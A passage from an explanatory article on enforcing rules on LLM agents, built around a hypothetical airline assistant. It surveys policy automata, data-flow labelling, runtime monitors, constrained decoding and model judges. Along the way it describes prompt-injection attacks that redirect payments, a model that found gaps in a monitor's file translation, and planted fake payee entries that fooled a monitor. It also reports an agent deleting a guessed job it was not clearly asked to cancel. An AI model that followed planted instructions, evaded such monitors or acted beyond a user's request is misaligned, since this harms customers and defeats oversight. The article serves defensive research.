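               for x in p.result)
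```

If the agent confuses the baggage fee with the fare and proposes $450, Sapien rejects the amount because the payment records contain no baggage fee of $450. The policy's author does not need to know the fee in advance.

Carrying data makes the automaton harder to run. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't specify the search words. After two searches, either result could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possible assignments. When the agent forwards message 9, the predicate "this is Acme's invoice" is true under only one of them, and Sapien drops the other.

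In Sapien, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy contains a hole that the model fills after the agent fetches the list. Progent instead lets a model update the policy as tool results come in. A Sapien predicate can also call a model to answer questions that code can't, such as whether an email is a fair summary.

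Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, and asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. This test is stricter than counting how often an agent falls for an attack. On AgentDojo, which was also used to test Progent, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a plain list of allowed tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the list ruled out 32.4%. A model looked for the attack sequences, so the search was not exhaustive, and people judged the cases that the automatic checks left open.

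Agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The delay is a bigger drawback, because writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task on average, long enough for an airline customer to notice. Like Progent, Sapien treats the user's request as trusted, so the airline would have to add the identity rule itself.

Regular expressions can describe some patterns that the four temporal operators can't, such as "a supervisor approves every second refund", which requires remembering whether the number of refunds so far is odd or even. Few companies need such patterns, so Sapien's stored values are the better reason to use it.

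### Labels on data

The order of calls isn't enough to enforce the private-data rule, because an email sent after a passport lookup may or may not contain the passport number. Data-flow rules track the data itself by labeling each value.

For the airline, let L(x) be the set of kinds of private data that may have influenced the value x. There are three rules:

1. When data enters, trusted code labels it. A passport number gets {passport}, an arrival time gets {itinerary}, and the opening hours of an airport get the empty set.
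2. When the program makes a value z from x and y, the labels combine: L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y).
3. Before a message leaves, a gate checks L(message) ⊆ C(recipient), where C(recipient) is the set of kinds that this recipient may receive.

The hotel may receive {itinerary}, and an unapproved address may receive nothing private.

Language models make the rule for combining labels awkward. Anything in the model's context may influence anything the model writes, so a message has to carry the labels of the entire context:

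| Step | Labels in the context afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the arrival time | {itinerary} | Allow |
| Email the hotel: "Arriving at 6 pm" | {itinerary} | Allow |
| Look up the passport for a visa question | {itinerary, passport} | Allow |
| Email the hotel: "Now arriving at 7 pm" | {itinerary, passport} | Refuse |

The last email contains nothing about the passport, so this is a false block. After enough lookups the assistant can write to hardly anybody.

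A simpler method searches the message for known values. It would let the 7 pm email through and catch a copied passport number, but it would miss "the guest will need a visa". Xiao and colleagues used value matching for a related purpose, to track where a recipient's address came from. ContrAgent treats a target as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. It blocks calls that would change something at an untrusted target, unless that target is on the task's list of legitimate targets. On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, this reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless cases. But the list came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real airline wouldn't have.

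### Keeping data out of the model's context

CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reduces false blocks by keeping the data away from the model that plans. It works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. It sees no emails, web pages or other outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
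3. If the program needs a fact from free text, such as a date in an email, a separate model without access to any tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before every tool call.

In the airline's case, the program would take the arrival time from the booking and put it in the email. A passport number in another variable wouldn't affect the email's label, so the message about 7 pm would go out. Planted text can't change the program, because the planning model finished writing it before the text was read.

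CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss in exchange for a security guarantee, but AgentDojo's tasks suit the method. Tiffany and colleagues object that CaMeL fixes the flow of the program in advance and supports only single-turn tasks. An airline's assistant needs more flexibility, because customers change their minds and its next step often depends on what it has just read.

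*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time but hides labelled results in variables. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. If it reads them, the context takes on the variable's label. The model can also query an isolated model whose answer must have a narrow form, such as yes or no, which makes it hard for a planted instruction to get through. Costa and colleagues found that hiding results this way let the agent complete a wider range of AgentDojo tasks under its security rules.

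A follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri and colleagues, 2026), argues that the share of completed tasks understates the value of these systems. It also counts how many consequential actions an agent can safely take without asking a person. This seems a fair addition, since a defence that asks for approval at every step may complete every task and still be useless.

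Tiffany and colleagues point out that data-flow systems approve any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced, so they don't stop an agent from making its own mistakes. If the assistant cancels the wrong booking using only trusted data, the system allows it because the data's labels don't violate any rule.

### Tether and operating-system calls

So far, every gate has relied on tool calls that name what they do. A coding agent can instead run a script, and the command `python report.py` doesn't reveal which files the script will read or where it will send them. Tether, from Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, therefore watches the program's requests to the operating system to open files, write to them or connect to a network:

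1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds outgoing web requests at a proxy.
2. It translates the requests to the operating system into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It updates the labels and checks each action against the policy.
4. It keeps the file changes if the policy allowed everything, and otherwise discards them. It decides on web requests as they come, since the program may need the reply.

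Each label has a level, from Public to Secret, and can also mark data as untrusted. Combining two levels gives the higher one. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and repeats the upload command. The copy gives the report the inventory's label, so Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. Copying a file doesn't change the label of the agent's context, because the file's content never enters that context.

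Tether can't always tell whether a script has passed data from one file to another, so it treats any script that reads one file and writes another as having done so. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every secret file on it, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sets of coding tasks. Tether stopped all 344 runs that contained an attack and raised a false alarm on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. The 344 attack runs include only actions of a kind that Tether can follow, which excludes background processes and database queries. The researchers also refined the policy over several rounds using traces from the benchmarks, so they didn't test it on unfamiliar material. Labels also don't protect against an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit.

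The airline's assistant can't run scripts, and that is much the simplest solution. If it could, a gate on `send_email` would be worth little.

### What the proofs cover

| System | What a rule can refer to | What its makers proved | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Order of calls, arguments, counts | Live gate and later audit agree on safety properties (a proof sketch) | The predicates are right and the contract matches the policy |
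| LeanGuard | Earlier events, time limits, database facts | It allows a call only if the policy's formula is true (computer-checked) | The database facts and confirmations are right, the policy is right, and no call bypasses the gate |
| Sapien | Allowed sequences, results of earlier calls | Nothing formal | The model writes a faithful policy, tools work as documented, and no call bypasses the gate |
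| Tether | Labels on files, hosts and the agent's context | Seven guarantees about the tested policy, for runs of any length (computer-checked) | It translates operating-system requests into actions correctly |

One of Tether's seven guarantees is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. This is stronger than LeanGuard's guarantee, which is that the program applies a policy correctly, whether or not the policy is good. ContrAgent's result concerns exact verdicts, but the software detects a violation only once the remaining formula simplifies to "false", which can happen after compliance has already become impossible.

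In practice, the failures came from the assumptions. Sistla and colleagues had a model attack Tether, and 40% of its attempts succeeded in the first round. The translation step had gaps. For example, it overlooked hard links, which give one file two names. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded. Sankar and colleagues audited the episodes that a model judge still flagged under LeanGuard and found wrongly generated confirmations. These came from a separate model that stood in for the confirmation screen. The proof doesn't cover this step because it starts only after the confirmation exists.

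### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well general rules about the order of actions detect attacks that other researchers had recorded. They checked the recordings without running any agents, by translating the tool calls into events and feeding these to MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits.

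Five rules each required approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, or changing devices or settings.

The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) in AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks whose steps look innocent individually, they flagged the harmful last step in 347 cases (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms.

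A gate that stopped three in ten harmless tasks would be unusable, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for picking out runs for people to review. But that rate is weak evidence about temporal logic, because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. A list of suspicious words would have done the same. On the banking tasks, where paying is the job, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

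The translation also caused errors here because it sorted tools by words in their names, and one of the words for an approval, "ack", also occurs in "Slack". Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. Two independently built monitors agreed on all 347 STAC cases. This is good evidence that they apply the logic correctly, but it is not evidence that the events were right.

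The results improved when a rule could use more of the trace. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient did not appear as a payee or sender in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this cut false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but the results went in the same direction on recordings from other models.

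Then Kekatos and colleagues attacked their own rule. In each flagged run, they planted one line, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker as a known payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the transfers it had flagged. They changed the rule to count a payee as known only if the name came in the reply to a lookup by the agent. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the change caused no missed detections or extra false alarms. The revised rule would probably still fail if the attacker could write into the looked-up record, for example in the description line of a small transfer to the victim.

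Without the planted lines, the weak rule and the repaired rule gave identical results. A benchmark that doesn't record where each value came from, and has no attacker who tries to fake it, can't show which of the two is safe. The recordings lack other information as well. R-Judge, in this table, is a third collection, with 571 records:

| Share of runs or records with | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
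|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| An identifiable recipient | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| A confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |

Because of the missing timestamps, Kekatos and colleagues could test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they had written themselves. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source and an approval number.

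Adding more fields won't be enough to test an approval rule on AgentDojo, because the user sends a single message and never gets a chance to approve anything. In the original *τ-bench*, a simulated customer keeps talking, and gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. But those recordings have no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

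## Constraining output while the model generates it

A gate for the form rule checks a finished refund request and rejects it if, say, the reason code is missing. The agent then has to write the request again. Constrained decoding can avoid this. The program that runs the model limits which tokens the model can choose at each step, so that it can't write a malformed request.

### Masking tokens

The probabilities from which the program picks each token come from scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. A token with the score zᵢ has the probability

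pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A constraint applies a mask, which sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity and so makes its probability zero. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the model is about to write the amount of a refund and gives "120" a probability of 50%, "about" 30% and "45" 20%. If the form requires a number, the mask removes "about", and the other two rise to 71% and 29%.

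A token is valid if some complete, correctly formed output can still follow it. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) states this in terms of an automaton that reads the output. A state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and a token is valid if it leads to a live state. This is the same test as the one for good prefixes, applied to text instead of actions.

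Like a gate, a mask can therefore stop the output from going irreparably wrong, but it can't make the model finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models constrained by a JSON schema sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, small models more often than large ones. The program then reaches its token limit and returns an incomplete request, so the airline should still check that each request is complete.

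### Regular expressions, schemas and grammars

If refund requests are single lines such as `K7R2 120.00 DUPLICATE_CHARGE`, a regular expression can describe them:

```
[A-Z][0-9][A-Z][0-9] [0-9]+\.[0-9][0-9] (BAGGAGE_LOST|DUPLICATE_CHARGE)
```

In this standard notation, unlike Sapien's, `+` means "one or more" and `|` means "or". A program can turn any such expression into a finite automaton.

Early tools checked the whole vocabulary at every step to find the valid tokens. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) do this check before generation starts. Their library, Outlines, stores a list of the valid tokens for each state of the automaton, so each step needs only a lookup. In their example, the format is a decimal number and the vocabulary has five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model picks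 ".2", the mask leaves only "42" and "1", because a number can't have a second decimal point.

Most applications use JSON, a text format with named fields, because other software can read it easily. A JSON schema lists the fields and what each may contain:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "booking": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z][0-9][A-Z][0-9]$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
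    "reason": {"enum": ["BAGGAGE_LOST", "DUPLICATE_CHARGE"]}
  },
  "required": ["booking", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The limit of 500 applies to each request separately, so it doesn't replace the refund cap's running total. Some engines may not enforce the limit at all, because engines differ substantially in their support for advanced schema features (*LLMStructBench*, 2026). Ordinary code should therefore also check the finished request against the schema.

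JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth. A finite automaton can't handle this because it has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep count of arbitrarily many open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting because its rules can refer to themselves, as in "a value is a number, a string or a list of values". A pushdown automaton can check text against such a grammar, using a stack to store where to return when the current bracket closes.

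### Tokens that cross a boundary

Tokens don't line up with the parts of a grammar. A single token may contain both the quotation mark that closes a field and the comma after it. In an example from Willard and Louf, a model has begun the name of a Python function with "f", and the next token, "oo(", finishes the name and opens a bracket. An engine that forbade such tokens would force the model to split ordinary text into tokens in a way it rarely saw in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this kind of mismatch can significantly lower accuracy, and proposed an engine that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible.

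Following every token through a stack would be slow with a vocabulary of 128,000, the size in Meta's Llama 3.1. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that the engine can determine whether most tokens are allowed from the current position in the current rule alone, so it can compute those answers in advance. Only tokens that run past the end of a rule require the full stack. Llama 3.1 had 1,134 of these with a JSON grammar, which Dong and colleagues reduced to 120 by also working out in advance what text could follow each rule. The engine prepares the mask while the graphics chip calculates the scores, so the user notices almost no delay.

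Constraining output is harder for agents because each tool has its own schema and the available tools change from one request to the next. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that *XGrammar-2*, which reuses the parts that different grammars share, prepares a new grammar over six times faster than earlier engines.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

A mask checks that a valid continuation exists, but not how likely the model was to write it. Suppose the airline charged a customer's baggage fee twice. Without a mask, the model would most likely give the reason as BAGGAGE_FEE_CHARGED_TWICE, which isn't on the list. It starts with BAGGAGE (A) with probability 90% and with DUPLICATE (B) with probability 10%. After A, it writes the only valid continuation, "_LOST", with probability 1%. After B, it always completes the valid code DUPLICATE_CHARGE.

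Both first tokens can lead to a valid code, so the mask allows both, and the model still starts with A 90% of the time. In those cases, the mask then removes every continuation except "_LOST", so the form is valid and gives the reason that the airline lost a bag.

Now suppose the program let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs. The probability of A among these is

P(A | valid) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%.

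| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | With masking | Among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: BAGGAGE | 90% | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| B: DUPLICATE | 10% | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Methods that try to avoid distortion usually aim for the last column. It preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs, so if the model was ten times as likely to write one valid output as another, it still is. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines keeping to the model's intent this way. The target doesn't measure whether the model was right.

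*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Let αₜ be the share of probability that the mask leaves at step t. Masking then produces a valid output x with probability

P(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

For BAGGAGE_LOST, this is 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9, as above. The distortion is greatest for outputs where the mask removes tokens that held nearly all of the model's probability.

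Masking can also distort probabilities when the model gives every string the same probability. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar requires a string that starts with 0 to continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

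### Remedies for the distortion

The simplest exact remedy is rejection sampling, in which the program lets the model write freely and retries until the output is valid. In the example, 10.9% of outputs are valid, so this would take about nine attempts on average. If the format is strict and the model rarely follows it, rejection sampling could take thousands of attempts.

Grammar-aligned decoding instead corrects each token's probability by multiplying it by the token's expected future grammaticality, which is the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from there without constraints. This chance is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are 0.009 and 0.1, and A again gets 8%. However, nobody can calculate this chance exactly for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation.

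A method called ASAp estimates it by first assuming that every continuation is valid, then lowering the estimate whenever it encounters an invalid one. In the airline example, a single visit to A would reveal that 99% of the continuations are invalid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge with realistic grammars. The paper's own method starts from a valid output and revises it repeatedly. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in return for much less computation.

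An airline could avoid needing any of these for its reason codes by listing the codes in the prompt, so that the model knows which ones exist, and adding a code for "other". The distortion occurs when the form doesn't accept what the model would otherwise write, and preventing that mismatch is easier than correcting for it.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a debate by reporting that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats hurt reasoning more. But it also found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a medical diagnosis test, where the model chooses from a list. When models answered in prose first and converted the answer afterwards, they scored nearly as well as when they answered only in prose.

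*CRANE* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the damage. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it solves longer problems by writing out intermediate steps. A grammar that accepts only the final answer prevents the model from writing those steps. *CRANE* adds rules to the grammar that allow reasoning, which raised scores by up to 10 percentage points on two tests of symbolic reasoning.

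*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking models for a format reduced their accuracy more than enforcing the format with a mask did. Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered questions in mathematics, science and logic. They got 61.5% right in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Better masks would therefore not recover most of the lost accuracy. The mask did raise the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%.

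The scores of three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) barely fell when the prompt specified a format, and some rose. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML, another text format with named fields. Its output was valid XML, but the answer field contained text like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. The same model did fine with masks for JSON, which its developers had probably trained it on.

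In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that a long JSON schema lowered Haiku's accuracy, which is compatible with the result from Lee and colleagues, who used simple schemas. On hard competition problems, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. The schema had fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and 49% of Haiku's answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%. With a short schema that had one field for reasoning, it did at least as well as in free text.

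Running out of space doesn't explain every drop in accuracy, since GPT-4o mini, an older model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without running out. Fan argues that writing a complicated format competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. The evidence that this also affects the strongest models is weak. On a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance. The result for Sonnet is also less certain, because when Fan repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's servers and keeps the original figure.

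Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. On balance, a short schema with room for reasoning seems to reduce a current commercial model's performance only a little, while a long schema or a small open model is worth testing first. Neither Fan nor Lee and colleagues measured what an airline's assistant does. Fan didn't test masks, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where a correct call requires the correct format.

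### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating reasoning from formatting. In one, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons with single-step formatting and worsened them in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11.

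Reasoning first also reduces the distortion from masking. Once the model has written "the customer paid the fee twice, so the code is DUPLICATE_CHARGE", nearly all its probability is on valid tokens, so the mask removes little. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes unconstrained drafts for this reason.

Engines can switch the mask on partway through a response. XGrammar-2 detects a tag that marks the start of a tool call and applies that tool's grammar from there. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, has a component that signals when the model is still reasoning and the grammar doesn't yet apply. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) uses this signal in its additions to vLLM.

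The airline should avoid forcing the model to start with a tool call. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it wrote the arguments without first working through the problem. If the airline has to force a call, it could add a short reasoning field to the schema before the amount and the reason code, since the model writes the fields in order. A conversion step also needs checking, because the model can make mistakes while copying. *Let Me Speak Freely?* reports occasional mistakes of this kind with a small Llama model.

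### Valid form, true content and permitted action

Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born, using a mask that allowed only years from 1900 to 1999. The model produced 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make many. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) asked models to extract facts into JSON. Nearly all of them could write valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. Software that receives the JSON usually can't detect which values are wrong.

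For the customer with the $120 baggage fee, a request has to pass three separate tests:

| Refund request | Valid form | True content | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about $120" | No | Yes | Yes, if the total stays within the cap |
| $450 for the fee | Yes | No | The refund cap alone would allow it |
| $120, after $400 in refunds today | Yes | Yes | No |
| $120, the first refund today | Yes | Yes | Yes |

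A mask handles the first column. The second requires the payment records, and the third requires the running total.

The application could build some of this into the mask by writing a new schema for each request. The schema might list only the verified customer's own bookings and set the maximum amount to what remains under the cap. But this can replace a forbidden call with a permitted one that the customer didn't ask for. Suppose a customer who owns K7R2 asks the assistant to cancel M3T9, which belongs to somebody else. A gate would refuse the call. A mask that allows only K7R2 would make the model write K7R2, and if that booking were eligible, the assistant would cancel the wrong flight. The log would contain an ordinary permitted call and no record of the attempt to cancel M3T9. The schema therefore needs an option for "none of these", and the gate should still check each call.

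### Agent-C and the logic solver

Agent-C, the system that refused the stranger's cancellation in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, connects generation to rules about the order of calls. Its rule language is close to the temporal logic described earlier. The identity rule for cancellations would look like this:

```
before(
  cancel_booking(booking=b), True,
  f:verify_identity(customer=c),
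  output(f) == "verified" && state(owner(b)) == c
)
```

It requires an earlier successful verification of the customer who owns the booking. With a model on the company's own servers, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again.
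2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts that the rules need, such as the booking's owner.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
4. If the answer is yes, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the tokens of the call and the model generates another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C gives up and puts an error message in the model's context.

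The solver checks each finished call before the tool runs, as a gate does, rather than checking each token. Controlling the tokens reduces the computation needed for a retry.

With OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C doesn't control tokens at all, because the providers don't reveal the probabilities it would need. It rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. This affects how to read the paper's best-known result, that GPT-5's conformance with the policy rose from 83.7% to 100% and its utility (the safe success rate) from 66.1% to 70.6%. Those figures stand in the abstract, and the detailed results, from the original *τ-bench*, are these:

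| GPT-5 | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance, 115 retail tasks | 91.9% | 100% |
| Conformance, 50 airline tasks | 71.3% | 100% |
| Conformance, 17 retail attacks | 70.6% | 100% |
| Conformance, 17 airline attacks | 78.4% | 100% |
| Utility, retail tasks | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Utility, airline tasks | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 83.7% is the average over all 199 cases, including the attacks. The utility figures in the abstract don't follow from the table. Weighted by the number of tasks, utility rose from 61.0% to 64.3%, a gain of 3.3 points rather than 4.5. Utility rose for both kinds of task, but more than half of the airline tasks still failed. As with LeanGuard, the method guarantees full conformance, so utility is the more informative measure.

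On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, controlling tokens and plain re-prompting both achieved 100% conformance. Controlling tokens gave higher utility, with 42.1% against 36.5% on retail tasks and 39.3% against 36.7% on airline tasks, and the model generated 40% to 54% fewer tokens. The checks still take time. With the larger Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without any guard.

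An airline that rents its model would therefore get the same protection from an ordinary gate that returns a reason for each refusal and lets the agent try again. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the database during a check, so the airline would still have to lock the booking record.

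## Rules that need a model's judgement

The search for known values described earlier would not stop the assistant from writing to a hotel, "Please give Ms Okafor a room on the ground floor, as she is still recovering from surgery." Any employee reading this would notice that it reveals information about her health, but no programmer could list in advance every sentence that reveals private information.

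### Why fixed predicates fall short

Developers of coding agents have the same problem. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with the agent's built-in permission patterns. A pattern can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't inspect content, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which forbids saving passwords in the project's code history. A classifier estimated that the built-in controls covered 16.6% of the written rules, and human labelling supported a lower figure.

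A rule that an action must be what the user asked for is just as hard to express in code. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The call was well formed, but nothing in it showed whether the user meant that job.

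*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a fixed predicate for deciding whether a banking assistant's customer requested a payment. Its gate counts a payment as requested if the customer named the recipient or the recipient appears in the transaction history. In 288 test runs with planted instructions, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of those runs, the agent followed the planted instructions and sent money to someone the customer had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because the recipients were in the transaction history, which does not show that the customer wanted to pay them this time.

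A judge can do better only if it is given the source of the instruction. Ray built 123 pairs of cases, each pair sharing the same tool call and the same instruction. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, so the call was unauthorised. A judge given only the call can't tell the two cases apart. When also given the source, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model gave both cases the same score in 108.

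### From a score to a verdict

A judge usually produces a score s, and the gate blocks the action if s is at or above a threshold θ. Ray's judges, for example, rate each action from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly a violation). The threshold determines both error rates:

miss rate = P(s < θ, given that the action breaks the rule)

false-block rate = P(s ≥ θ, given that the action is permitted)

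Here is an invented judge for the airline's emails, with only three possible scores:

| Score | Emails that contain private data | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 70% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 10% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 20% of the emails with private data and blocks 10% of the harmless ones. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 30%. The airline has to decide which error is worse. It can't take back a medical detail sent to a stranger, while a harmless email that was blocked may only need a second attempt.

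Which model is the better judge can depend on the share of tasks a company wants handled automatically. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models that choose an agent's permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large, a small classifier trained for the purpose, withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. Yet whenever Haiku was set to handle less than 84% of tasks automatically, RoBERTa-large could be set to handle at least as many with less risk. Haiku was the better choice only for a company that wanted to go above 84%.

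### Fixed categories, a written policy or a single predicate

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a judge with fixed categories of harmful content. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", and a company can use it without writing a policy. On 60 tool calls that Ray had labelled, it caught 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, it caught 54% at a similar false-block rate. An instruction to send money to an unfamiliar account contains nothing offensive or dangerous in itself, so a judge trained on harmful content may well pass it.

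A model that reads a written policy can apply the company's own rules, and the company can change them by editing the text. PolicyGuard, for example, turns a policy document into checklists, and a model then reads the whole conversation before every tool call that would change something. The drawback is that the model also decides questions that code could settle.

Yu and colleagues found that even a strong model gets such questions wrong. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 calls from the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, and its verdicts differed from those of a hand-written program on 77 of them. In 30 of these, the conversation record showed that the model was wrong. For instance, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements were about what the policy meant, such as whether one "yes" from the customer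 covers several changes announced together. The program was wrong in three, and one remained unresolved. The sample deliberately included many violations, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary traffic.

The model was still useful as a second opinion. When Yu and colleagues had it review their gate's refusals, it helped them find that the gate was refusing cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows. The hand-written program couldn't detect this error because it contained the same mistake.

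A developer can also call a judge for one predicate inside a formal rule. The private-data rule would then be:

block if the recipient is not approved ∧ judge("the message contains private data")

Code checks the list of approved addresses, so the judge can't get that part wrong and sees only the emails sent to other addresses. Suppose nine in ten harmless emails go to approved addresses. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of the harmless emails it sees would then block only 1% of all harmless emails. This seems the best choice for the airline, provided the approved recipients may receive whatever the assistant sends them. If the hotel may receive only arrival times, a judge needs to check the emails sent to it too.

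### Small error rates over 20 steps

If a judge wrongly blocks 10% of permitted actions and its errors are independent, a fully compliant run of 20 steps has a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of avoiding a false block. About 88% of compliant runs would therefore have at least one.

If 1% of steps are violations, the probability that a given step is a missed violation is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The share of runs with at least one missed violation is then

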